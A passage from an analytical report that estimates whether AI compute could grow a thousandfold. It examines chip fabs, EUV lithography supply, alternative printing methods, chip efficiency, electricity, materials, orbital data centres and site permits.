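We can use these times to roughly estimate the lead time in a fully automated industry. If it took one year to build and equip a fab, nine months to raise its yield, three months to process the first wafers at full output and one month to test and package the chips, the lead time would be just over two years, compared with three and a half to almost six today. By the earlier calculation, chip capacity would fall about 1.4 years behind the rest of industry before it began doubling at the same pace.

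That estimate assumes EUV machines arrive within the first year. If a new mirror plant took two years and ASML then needed four months to assemble and install each machine, the lead time would be 3.4 years, and chip capacity would fall about 2.3 years behind. Automating mirror production could therefore save more time than building fabs faster.

### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer expected much slower growth. The engineer estimated how chipmaking would change over the next two to three years if AI could do all digital office work ten times as fast as people. SEMI, a chip industry trade association, expected leading-edge capacity to grow 14% a year. The engineer thought such AI, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise that growth rate by only 20–30%, to between 16.8% and 18.2% a year.

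A thousandfold increase would take 53 years at 14% annual growth and 41 years at 18.2%. But the engineer's forecast covered only three years, which explains much of the result. Fabs that open within three years are mostally already under construction. New AI could improve their yield and help finish them sooner, but a fab started after the AI arrived would contribute little within that time. Growth could therefore be much faster over ten years even if AI had only a small effect in the first three.

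The engineer acknowledged that the range is also partly a guess. The engineer was 70% to 80% confident in the analysis of present bottlenecks, but much less confident about what advanced AI could do. The post lists plausible constraints but does not calculate the 20% to 30% increase from them. It also gives inconsistent figures for ASML's EUV machines, with about 65 shipped a quarter in one place and 65 made a year in another. The yearly figure matches ASML's capacity in 2026, so the quarterly one is four times too high.

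Growth without such AI has already exceeded the engineer's faster case. ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 would increase the number of installed EUV machines by about 25% a year if chipmakers retire none. Production of leading-edge chips won't necessarily grow as fast, since memory makers buy some of the machines and newer chips may need more exposures. But Epoch AI's figures show that the world made about 50% more 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025 than in 2024. The 14% baseline appears too low for the AI boom, so raising it by a fifth to three-tenths gives a poor forecast.

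If AI helped ASML grow from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, the engineer would conclude that organisation, rather than physics, had been limiting production. ASML plans to make about 110 in 2028, little more than half the engineer's threshold. Orders for mirrors and light sources would probably show a year or more in advance whether ASML could exceed that plan.

### Skilled labour

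In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identified skilled labour as a limit on growth over the next decade. They concluded that manufacturing capacity alone was unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. They saw this as a reason to doubt some forecasts of near-term transformative AI, but thought chip production could still expand significantly.

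Their limit is far above what a thousandfold increase would require. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Running continuously at that speed, the 31 million H100-equivalents in use in the autumn of 2026 could perform about 2 × 10³⁰ operations a year. A thousand times as many chips could perform about 2 × 10³³ operations a year and would need about 500 years to reach 10³⁶ operations.

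Even if compute grew 2.5-fold a year and reached the thousandfold target in 2034, all chips would have performed less than 1% of the limit of 10³⁶ operations by the end of that year. The limit would matter only if compute grew more than fivefold a year until then. If cumulative compute rose in proportion to the supply of skilled labour, AI that increased this supply tenfold would raise the limit to 10³⁷. But the thousandfold target doesn't require a higher limit, and EUV machines would run short long before compute reached the current one.

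Labour could still hold back some parts of the chain, even where it is a small share of the cost. In an online debate about AI and chipmaking, one participant argued that labour was not a key bottleneck because it makes up only 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern fab. Another replied that this share does not show how much output would grow if labour became plentiful. This participant used a standard formula in which output equals *L*^α × *K*^(1−α), where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and α is labour's share of costs. If α is 0.25 and the number of workers stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in output requires 10,000 times as much capital. If robots and AI increase labour along with capital, the same increase requires only a thousand times as much of each.

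The formula assumes that machines and workers can partly replace each other, but chipmaking is less flexible. A hundred more technicians can't make up for a missing EUV machine, and extra polishing machines may be useless without someone who knows how to correct a mirror. If Zeiss needs a thousand specialists for today's output, ten doublings of output would require about a million at the same productivity. People could not gain the necessary experience fast enough if output doubled every year, but software that had learned to do the work could run in every new plant. The main uncertainty is how long AI would take to learn skills that only a few hundred people now have, because much of that knowledge comes from handling mirrors and may not be written down.

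## Getting more compute from each lithography machine

If EUV machines stay slow to build, some of the thousandfold increase in compute could come from faster machines, rival suppliers, fabs that don't use EUV, or chips that provide more compute per wafer.

### Going back to 7-nanometre chips

Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips, such as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, without EUV. They use deep ultraviolet light instead, which is too coarse to print the finest lines in one pass, so they split the pattern across several masks and print them in turn, a technique called multi-patterning. In the March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel whether AI companies could return to 7-nanometre chips if EUV machines ran short.

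The host noted that the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the B100, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, a little over 1,000 trillion. The B100 is only about three times as fast at the same precision, and engineers could repeat some of its design improvements on the older 7-nanometre process. If the world has about as many 7-nanometre wafers as 3-nanometre ones, and each 7-nanometre wafer provides half as much compute, the older wafers might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

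The gap per wafer looks even smaller, because a Blackwell chip has two large dies and an A100 has one. Dylan Patel put Blackwell at 1,000 to 2,000 trillion operations per second, which would make each die 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast as an A100.

Dylan Patel agreed that companies might use old fabs if compute became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power, but he thought it unlikely on a large scale. One reason is that Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic, its successor Hopper for 8-bit, and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so comparing the chips at 16 bits leaves out much of the progress. A new 7-nanometre design could use low-precision arithmetic too, but Patel expected a large gap to remain. Even at 16 bits, he put Rubin at about 5,000 trillion operations a second, which is eight times as many per die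 as an A100.

His other reason was that developers using weaker chips must spread a model over more of them, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. By his figures, tens to hundreds of terabytes a second can move inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as Hopper, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

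That example partly supports the host, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process. Finer transistors can't explain the 20-fold gap, so most of it must come from design, networking and memory. Engineers could copy some of those improvements at 7 nanometres, as Huawei did when it joined two dies in one package. Dylan Patel replied that other improvements would not fit on the old process, and that any packaging technique that works at 7 nanometres probably also works at 3.

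If there are as many 7-nanometre wafers as 3-nanometre wafers, and each provides half as much compute, using all of them raises total compute 1.5-fold, or 0.6 of a doubling. If each provides an eighth as much, the gain is 0.2 of a doubling. Either gain would shrink as leading-edge production grew, and the older fabs would add less than 1% once leading-edge fabs produced a hundred times as much compute as today.

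New 7-nanometre fabs could add more compute, but multi-patterning is slow. A 7-nanometre chip needs up to 34 patterning steps without EUV and nine with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The fabs would need many more immersion machines, which ASML was also struggling to supply in 2026. The chips would also need memory, which accounts for about 40% of the EUV exposures needed for each gigawatt. So even if no logic chips used EUV, the same EUV machines could support only about 2.4 times as many gigawatts, and each gigawatt would provide less compute.

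### Brighter light and finer patterns

ASML can also make each EUV machine faster by using a brighter light source, which shortens each exposure. In February 2026 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, up from 600 watts. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML raised the number of tin droplets from 60,000 to 100,000 a second, hit them with stronger laser pulses, and shaped each droplet before the main pulse.

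EUV machines process about 220 wafers an hour today. According to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026), an ASML executive expected 330 by 2030, which would multiply output per machine by 1.5. Tom's Hardware published a slower roadmap, with 300 in 2030–2031, 330 in 2032–2033 and at least 400 from a later design. Van Gerven put the eventual limit at 400 to 500, which would be 1.8 to 2.3 times today's output.

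Fabs may have to use some of the extra light to print small features accurately rather than to expose wafers faster. Light arrives as separate photons, and random variation can leave a tiny feature with too few. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, told Semiconductor Engineering that smaller features would need more photons per square centimetre. If a new process needed 30% more light, a source 1.67 times as bright would make exposures only 1.28 times as fast.

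Better mirrors would help too. Each mirror absorbs about 40% of the light, so after six of them only 5% remains. If each reflected 65% instead of 60%, about 1.6 times as much light would reach the wafer.

Another way to save time is to use high-NA machines, which can print in one exposure some layers that take an ordinary machine several. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a wider cone prints finer detail. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the smallest printable feature from 13 to 8 nanometres. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel found one high-NA exposure could replace three ordinary ones. If a layer needs three exposures, an ordinary machine that prints 220 wafers an hour finishes 73 an hour. A current high-NA machine finishes 175, or 2.4 times as many.

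AI chips would gain less from high-NA machines. With today's masks, a high-NA machine exposes only half the usual area, so a large die needs two precisely aligned exposures. This stitching lowers the speed to 135 wafers an hour. High-NA is also slower on any layer that an ordinary machine can print in one pass. If a wafer needs 20 ordinary exposures, including six for two layers that take three passes each, switching those two layers to high-NA would cut total exposure time by only about 14%.

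Chipmakers are adopting the machines gradually. Intel already uses high-NA for some layers of a laptop processor and has put more than a million wafers through the machines, including test and research wafers, according to its joint announcement with ASML (2026). TSMC intends to start volume production with them in 2030, according to a separate joint announcement with ASML (2026). ASML and TSMC also want to double the width of masks from 6 to 12 inches, with a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. Larger masks could raise the machines' output by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

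A high-NA machine costs about $380 million, roughly twice as much as an ordinary one, and Intel needed 250 engineers and six months to assemble one. Over the next decade, high-NA machines seem more likely to keep exposures per wafer from rising than to multiply output.

### Chinese lithography

China is trying to build its own EUV machines because export controls stop ASML from selling it any. In early 2025, engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype that generates EUV light, but it had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic. One Chinese research group has produced about 100 watts of EUV light. In October 2026, the startup Langdao Silex showed another source that produces just over 15 watts and expected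 to need three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts in South Korea doubted China would have a commercially useful machine within a decade. One suggested that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Dylan Patel was more optimistic, expecting working Chinese machines by 2030, though not in large numbers, and much greater production over the next five to ten years. ASML needed five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production, so a large Chinese contribution before the mid-2030s is unlikely.

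China's older lithography technology is closer to use, but the machines are still scarce. Chinese toolmakers planned about five immersion machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. The toolmakers also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the flagship Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses.

The Chinese foundry SMIC has already made an advanced phone processor without EUV, but in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights judged the process unsuitable for data-centre chips because too few would work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 60% of small dies work and defects fall at random, then 0.6⁸, or less than 2%, of dies eight times as large will work. Designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the defective sections, but a fab with that many defects would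 still waste much of its capacity.

### X-rays, electron beams and nanoimprint

Several American startups want to replace ASML's light source. Substrate uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays, whose shorter wavelength can print finer lines. It says it has printed 12-nanometre features and could cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from about $100,000 to under $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*. Running a working fab is much harder than printing a clear test pattern, and Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) considered the company unlikely to succeed.

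Inversion Semiconductor is at an earlier stage. It plans to use a laser to turn gas into plasma and make fast electrons give off light close to X-rays in wavelength. The company hopes to speed up chip production 15-fold but is several years from a test machine, according to 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026). Its laser is about 30 metres long. Its disclosed funding was little more than $1 million, part of which it shares with a national laboratory, while ASML spends about $5 billion a year on research.

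Electron beams can draw very fine patterns without a mask, but they are slow because they draw bit by bit, while light prints a whole area at once. China's Xizhi machine uses an electron beam. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* concluded that only EUV combines such precision with high speed. TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world* reports that a Russian project using many cathodes aims to cut the time to expose a wafer from two weeks to five minutes. Even if it succeeded, each machine would print 12 wafers an hour, about a twentieth of an EUV machine's rated speed.

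Nanoimprint presses a patterned template into soft resist, like a stamp. Canon sells a machine that does this for $15 million to $20 million. It prints 80 to 100 wafers an hour, so for the price of one ordinary EUV machine a chipmaker could buy about ten and print several times as many wafers. However, Tom's Hardware reported that the machine aligns successive layers less precisely, to within 2.4 to 3.2 nanometres compared with about 1.1 for EUV, and that a particle caught under the template can ruin a die. No major foundry has committed to using it for logic chips in volume. Storage chips are a more likely use because their patterns are repetitive. A Chinese startup says it can use nanoimprint to make optical chips, but the technology's value for volume production and for other kinds of chip is debated (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without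 DUV*).

Another Chinese startup hopes to avoid EUV by making transistors from semiconductors only a few atoms thick. It has opened a pilot line and wants to match 5-nanometre chips by 2029 (Jiang 2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*). The line uses 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the usual 12-inch ones. Any of these methods could matter by the late 2030s, but in 2026 none offers a reliable way to make more AI processors.

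### Better chips and longer use

Better processors could supply more compute per wafer than any of the alternatives to EUV. A wafer would provide 20 times as much compute after ten years at the 1.35-fold yearly gain that AI 2027 assumed, and six times as much at 1.2-fold. Dylan Patel's figures roughly support this range of yearly gains. 16-bit speed per die rose between 12% and 34% a year from the A100 in 2020 to Blackwell in 2024, and about 41% a year from the A100 to Rubin.

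Stacking transistors could help sustain these gains. Logic circuits combine two complementary types of transistor, which chipmakers now place side by side. Putting one type above the other could at most double the number of transistors in a given area. The second layer adds manufacturing steps, some of them lithographic, so compute per exposure would increase less than twofold. Chipmakers do not yet mass-produce stacked transistors.

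AI could also improve chip designs by comparing far more layouts than human engineers can, reducing the distance data travels and tailoring processors to particular models. The 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell suggests that design can greatly increase useful output on the same process, though a count of peak operations would not include most of that gain.

Tailoring a chip to one kind of AI model is risky because models may change. Tesla's Dojo joined 25 dies into a unit the size of a wafer. Dylan Patel called it probably still the best chip for convolutional neural networks, which mainly process images, but it was poorly suited to transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Faster design would reduce this risk, because engineers could replace a specialised chip soon after models changed. How much AI would speed up progress is a guess, but if it raised the yearly gain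 in compute per wafer from 1.35-fold to 1.5-fold for five years, each wafer would end up with 1.7 times as much compute as otherwise.

Memory could cancel much of the benefit of better logic wafers. Suppose logic wafers provided ten times as much compute, but each operation still needed as much memory as before and memory wafers did not improve. Producing the chips for the amount of compute that a gigawatt supports today would take about 950,000 EUV exposures instead of 2 million, so compute per EUV machine would only about double. Larger gains would require denser memory or models that need less of it.

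Companies can also keep old chips longer. Dylan Patel estimated that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and he had seen AI developers agree to pay $2.40 an hour for two-year-old chips. The same chip does more valuable work when it runs newer models, so an H100 was worth more in 2026 than when it was new.

Making chips last longer adds little compute when production is growing fast. If chip output grows 1.4-fold a year, extending chip life from five years to ten raises deployed compute by 19%, or a quarter of a doubling. If output doubles every year, the gain is only 3%, because chips more than five years old are a small part of the total.

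### How much room physics leaves

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient within the current paradigm. At the recent rate of 1.3-fold a year, that would take 20 years.

In the same note, Forethought also calculated a more distant limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least eight bits, which Forethought rounded up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought estimated that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement.

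The starting figure is somewhat generous. An H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, which works out to about 3 × 10¹² operations per joule. From that level, the gap is a factor of about ten million. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

However, these figures measure operations per joule, and when fabs are scarce, chipmakers need more operations per wafer. If a new chip runs at the same speed on half the power, operations per joule double, but fabs must still make as many wafers for the same amount of compute. Running chips more slowly at a lower voltage can also save energy, but then companies need more chips to do the same work.

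Heat links energy efficiency to compute per wafer. Once a die gives off as much heat as its cooling can remove, it can run faster only if each operation uses less energy. Better efficiency therefore allows more compute per wafer, but engineers still have to find room for the circuits. Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency equals 7.6 doublings, but that improvement wouldn't by itself provide 7.6 of the ten doublings of compute in a thousandfold increase.

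### How many doublings these routes could supply

The ranges below are rough judgements of how much each route could add in ten years. The first row includes high-NA EUV, stacked transistors and AI-assisted design, because listing them separately would count the same progress twice.

| Route | Gain after ten years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better chip designs and processes | 6- to 20-fold | 2.6–4.3 |
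| Faster EUV machines | 1.4- to 2-fold | 0.5–1.0 |
| Chinese machines and other printing methods | Up to 1.3-fold | 0–0.4 |
| Longer use of old chips | Up to 1.2-fold | 0–0.2 |
| Existing 7-nanometre fabs | Almost none by then | About 0 |
| All routes | 9- to 60-fold | 3.1–5.9 |

The upper total requires every route to succeed and memory to improve as fast as logic, so about four doublings is a safer estimate. Four doublings would cut the number of EUV machines needed for a thousandfold increase in production from 70,000 to about 4,400, if all of them made AI chips. That is still 16 times the number chipmakers had at the start of 2026.

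## Checking power, materials and sites

A thousand times as much compute would also need more electricity, metals and sites for data centres. Many companies can build power plants or open mines, while only one makes EUV machines. The quantities required are still large enough to check separately.

### Electricity for a thousandfold increase

Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by that type's maximum rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

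By the autumn of 2026, deployed compute had grown to about 1.55 times the amount sold by the end of 2025, but newer chips use less energy per operation. Epoch AI puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year, though its doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 30%, which matches the gain from Nvidia's A100 to its B200. Assuming half a year of progress at the 30% annual rate, the chips running in autumn 2026 would draw about 40 gigawatts at full load.

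Other estimates fall on both sides of this figure. The research firm TrendForce expected data centres to need 161 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, a third of it (54 gigawatts) for AI servers, according to Yicai's *机构：预估2026年全球数据中心电力需求容量将达161GW，年增约31%* (2026). Gartner (2026) forecast electricity use instead of capacity. It expected data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, with servers built for AI using 31% of that, or 20 gigawatts on average. Average use is lower than capacity because chips don't always run at full power and many start work partway through the year.

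The world used 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember reported by Argus Media. That is an average of about 3,600 gigawatts. With today's chips, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 40,000 gigawatts, which is 11 times as much electricity and about twice the world's total energy supply, including oil, coal and gas. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) puts that total supply at just over 600 exajoules in 2025. The increase would take 5.5 times the world's electricity if we start from Gartner's figure, and 15 times if we start from TrendForce's.

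More efficient chips would reduce these amounts:

| Efficiency compared with 2026 | Years needed at 1.3-fold a year | Power for 1,000 times the compute | Compared with world electricity use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 40,000 GW | 11 times |
| 10 times | 9 | 4,000 GW | 1.1 times |
| 100 times | 18 | 400 GW | 11% |

Power is therefore mainly a problem if compute grows quickly. If the thousandfold increase took 20 years, chips could become about 190 times as efficient, close to the 200-fold gain that Epoch AI considers possible within the current paradigm. AI would then need only five times as much power as in 2026. If the increase took ten years, chips would become 14 times as efficient, and AI would need about 2,900 gigawatts, or 80% of what the world used in 2025.

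At the recent pace, compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so AI's power needs grow 1.9-fold a year. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that world electricity use will grow by only 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. If all these rates continued, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world by early 2034, about when compute reached its thousandfold target.

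### Power for the first few doublings

Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that US data centres for AI could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the research company BloombergNEF forecast 194 gigawatts for all US data centres in 2035, a fifth of the country's power. Seven months earlier, it had forecast 106 gigawatts.

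The IEA is more cautious in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 1.25-fold a year. It expects shortages of grid equipment and chips to prevent faster growth in the near term, but thinks demand could exceed its projection after 2030.

Patel argued in a March 2026 interview that expanding US power would not be a problem. The interview's prices support this. Renting a gigawatt of AI compute costs roughly $10 billion a year, and the electricity costs about $0.9 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so doubling the electricity price would raise the total by less than a tenth. Companies are also ordering equipment well ahead. According to Patel, Google's 2026 capital spending included deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029.

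On-site gas turbines let companies avoid waiting for a grid connection. xAI used them to get its 140-megawatt Colossus data centre running quickly. But the IEA estimates that a data centre with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to keep the supply reliable as demand swings. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so turbines are scarce too. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. It found that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned US projects.

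Many announced data centres will never use the power in their plans. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that companies will build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach full capacity. On that basis, only a quarter of the planned power would be used.

Most operators prefer to connect to the grid, but connections are slow. TrendForce's *2026 AI Server Outlook* estimated that servers at the five largest North American cloud companies would need 18 gigawatts in 2026, but that the companies would add only 15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Data centres could get connections faster by using less power when demand on the grid peaks. Ostrovsky reports that cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25% during these peaks could free 76 gigawatts of grid capacity. Operators would first have to solve the technical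 problems of shutting down part of a data centre on request.

Patel's argument is convincing for this decade, because AI companies can outbid other users for a modest share of the world's turbines and electricity. But 100 gigawatts is only 2.5 times the power AI chips worldwide could draw in 2026, or 1.3 doublings. AI companies couldn't buy 11 times the world's electricity at any price until someone had built the plants to generate it.

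### Gas, solar and nuclear power on a larger scale

Natural gas could supply 40,000 gigawatts for only about 11 years. That assumes burning all of the world's remaining recoverable gas, about 790 trillion cubic metres according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with each cubic metre containing 10 kilowatt-hours of heat and power plants turning half of it into electricity. If chips were ten times as efficient, AI would need 4,000 gigawatts and the gas would last over a century. Gas supplied 21% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and AI alone would still need more than five times as much gas power as the world generated that year. The carbon emissions would also be enormous.

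Solar power is growing much faster. Solar panels generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, 636 TWh more than in 2024, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That increase averages 73 gigawatts, more than all AI chips could draw in autumn 2026. Solar generation has doubled about every three years. If that continued, it would average 4,000 gigawatts in about 2036 and 40,000 in about 2046. Other users would want much of that electricity, so AI companies would have to wait longer or pay for faster expansion.

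Data centres also need power at night. A one-gigawatt site that gets little solar power for 16 hours a day needs about 16 gigawatt-hours of storage. The world installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, by Ember's estimate, which is enough for about 16 gigawatts of data centres. At 4,000 gigawatts, data centres would need about 256 times the storage installed that year. Storage is becoming more affordable, since battery prices fell 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025.

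Nuclear plants run at night and take up little land, but builders would have to start many more of them. Work began on just over 12 gigawatts of reactors in 2025 (Razzouk, 2026, *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*). At that pace, 4,000 gigawatts would take more than 300 years, so nuclear power could contribute much only if factories learned to mass-produce reactors.

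### How a change of energy source affects growth

An industrial explosion would need power for its factories as well as its data centres. Binder used input-output tables to estimate how the energy source affects the maximum self-reproduction rate. The model replaces all fossil fuels with electricity and assumes that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, because motors waste less energy than engines. This raises total electricity demand by 42%. The results below assume emergency utilisation and, for solar and nuclear, projected 2030 costs.

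| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times as much equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |

These rates leave out construction delays and household consumption. Binder's assumed delays lower the fossil-fuel rate from 0.79 to 0.66. Similar delays would lower the solar rate from 0.45 to about 0.40, a doubling every 1.7 years. The nuclear rate would probably fall more, because reactors take years to build.

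Four hours of storage is too little for an economy powered by solar alone, because factories at emergency utilisation run day and night and would have no power for most of the night. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder acknowledges that a real grid would mix several sources and need storage, transmission and backup that the model leaves out. Wind would help, since it also blows at night and gives a growth rate of 0.65 by itself.

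Four hours of battery storage lower the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.45. As a rough extrapolation, if each additional four hours requires the same amount of extra equipment, 12 hours would lower it to about 0.27, a doubling every two and a half years. But if batteries cost a third as much as Binder assumed, 12 hours would slow growth no more than four hours do in the table. Binder took these costs from 2024 projections, before battery prices fell sharply in 2025, so the model may overestimate the price of storage even though it underestimates the amount needed.

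### Copper, iron and oil

Fast growth would also use up the best mines and wells. Miners then need more equipment to produce each tonne or barrel. Binder estimated how much more they would need if the economy were two, five or ten times its present size:

| Resource | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | About 2 | 3–4 |
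| Oil | About 2 | Not possible | Not possible |

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly another 800 million. The copper content of the average ore fell from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Each time it halves, a mine has to process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Below about 0.1%, most of the copper is scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

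Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Iron is less of a concern because even poor ores contain about half as much iron as the best ones. Binder estimates that the extra equipment for mining metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

Some scarcer metals could cause more trouble. Many strong motor magnets contain dysprosium, which miners can obtain only along with large amounts of other rare earths that few people want. In an economy five times as large, producing a tonne of dysprosium would take about four times as much equipment. Robot makers could use ferrite magnets instead, but those store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

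Oil would run short first. The world has used 1,572 billion barrels and has about 1,500 billion left. Binder estimates that building today's equipment and structures took about 500 billion barrels. Doubling that stock while running the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, so industry would have to switch to other energy sources by about its second doubling.

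The estimates only cover growth to ten times today's economy, or 3.3 doublings. A thousandfold increase in copper use would take 800 billion tonnes, while known and undiscovered deposits contain about 5 to 6 billion. Mining a thousand times as much iron ore each year would exhaust the 800 billion tonnes of identified resources within four months. So the whole economy could not grow a thousandfold with today's mix of materials.

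Compute could grow a thousandfold because it wouldn't need a thousand times as much of every input. If chips were ten times as efficient, AI would need slightly more electricity than the world uses now. Supplying it would mean building roughly a second world power system, plus the data centres. Demand for metals would then be closer to Binder's estimates for a doubled economy than to those for one a thousand times larger.

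### The limit from sunlight

In early 2025, Forethought put AI's share of world electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and suggested that it could rise 100-fold, to 10% to 30%. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses. Together, these two factors would allow a 300,000-fold increase in AI's power supply.

AI has since used up some of that room. Its 40 gigawatts of capacity in autumn 2026 equal about 1% of world electricity, while Gartner's consumption figure gives about 0.5%. AI's share could therefore rise only 10- to 60-fold before reaching 10% to 30%. Multiplying that by 3,000 gives a ceiling of 30,000 to 180,000 times today's level, still far above a thousandfold increase, even if chips became no more efficient.

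But the factor of 3,000 is extremely generous. Generating 3,000 times today's electricity with panels that convert 20% of sunlight would use more than half of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface, including the oceans. The land needed for the thousandfold target is more manageable. If solar farms generate an average of 10 watts per square metre, day and night, 40,000 gigawatts would take 4 million square kilometres, or nearly 3% of the world's land. If chips were ten times more energy-efficient, that would fall to 400,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of California.

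### Data centres in orbit

Putting data centres on satellites could avoid the need for land. Sunlight is stronger above the atmosphere, and some orbits are almost always sunny, so data centres there would need few batteries. About three square kilometres of panels that convert a quarter of the light could supply a gigawatt. Forethought estimates that solar power throughout the solar system could capture about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth.

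The equipment would be hard to launch and maintain. If the panels, chips and other parts weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt of equipment would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take 100 launches of a rocket that carried 100 tonnes. At that rate, 4,000 gigawatts would take 400,000 launches. Satellites would also need large radiators because there is no air or water to carry heat away, and technicians could not easily replace failed chips.

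The first projects were small. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month for two test satellites by early 2027. Patel did not expect orbital data centres to become practical this decade. Cheap launches could change that, but the satellites would use chips from the same fabs as data centres on the ground. While chips are scarce, every chip that waits months for a launch or fails in orbit wastes some of the fabs' output.

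### Permission to build

Developers need sites as well as power. The largest data centre that Epoch AI (2026) tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater project in Wisconsin, which should have about 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2028. A thousandfold increase in compute would take about 18,000 sites of that size with today's chips, or 1,800 with chips ten times as efficient. Fewer sites might be needed if they kept getting larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record size for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

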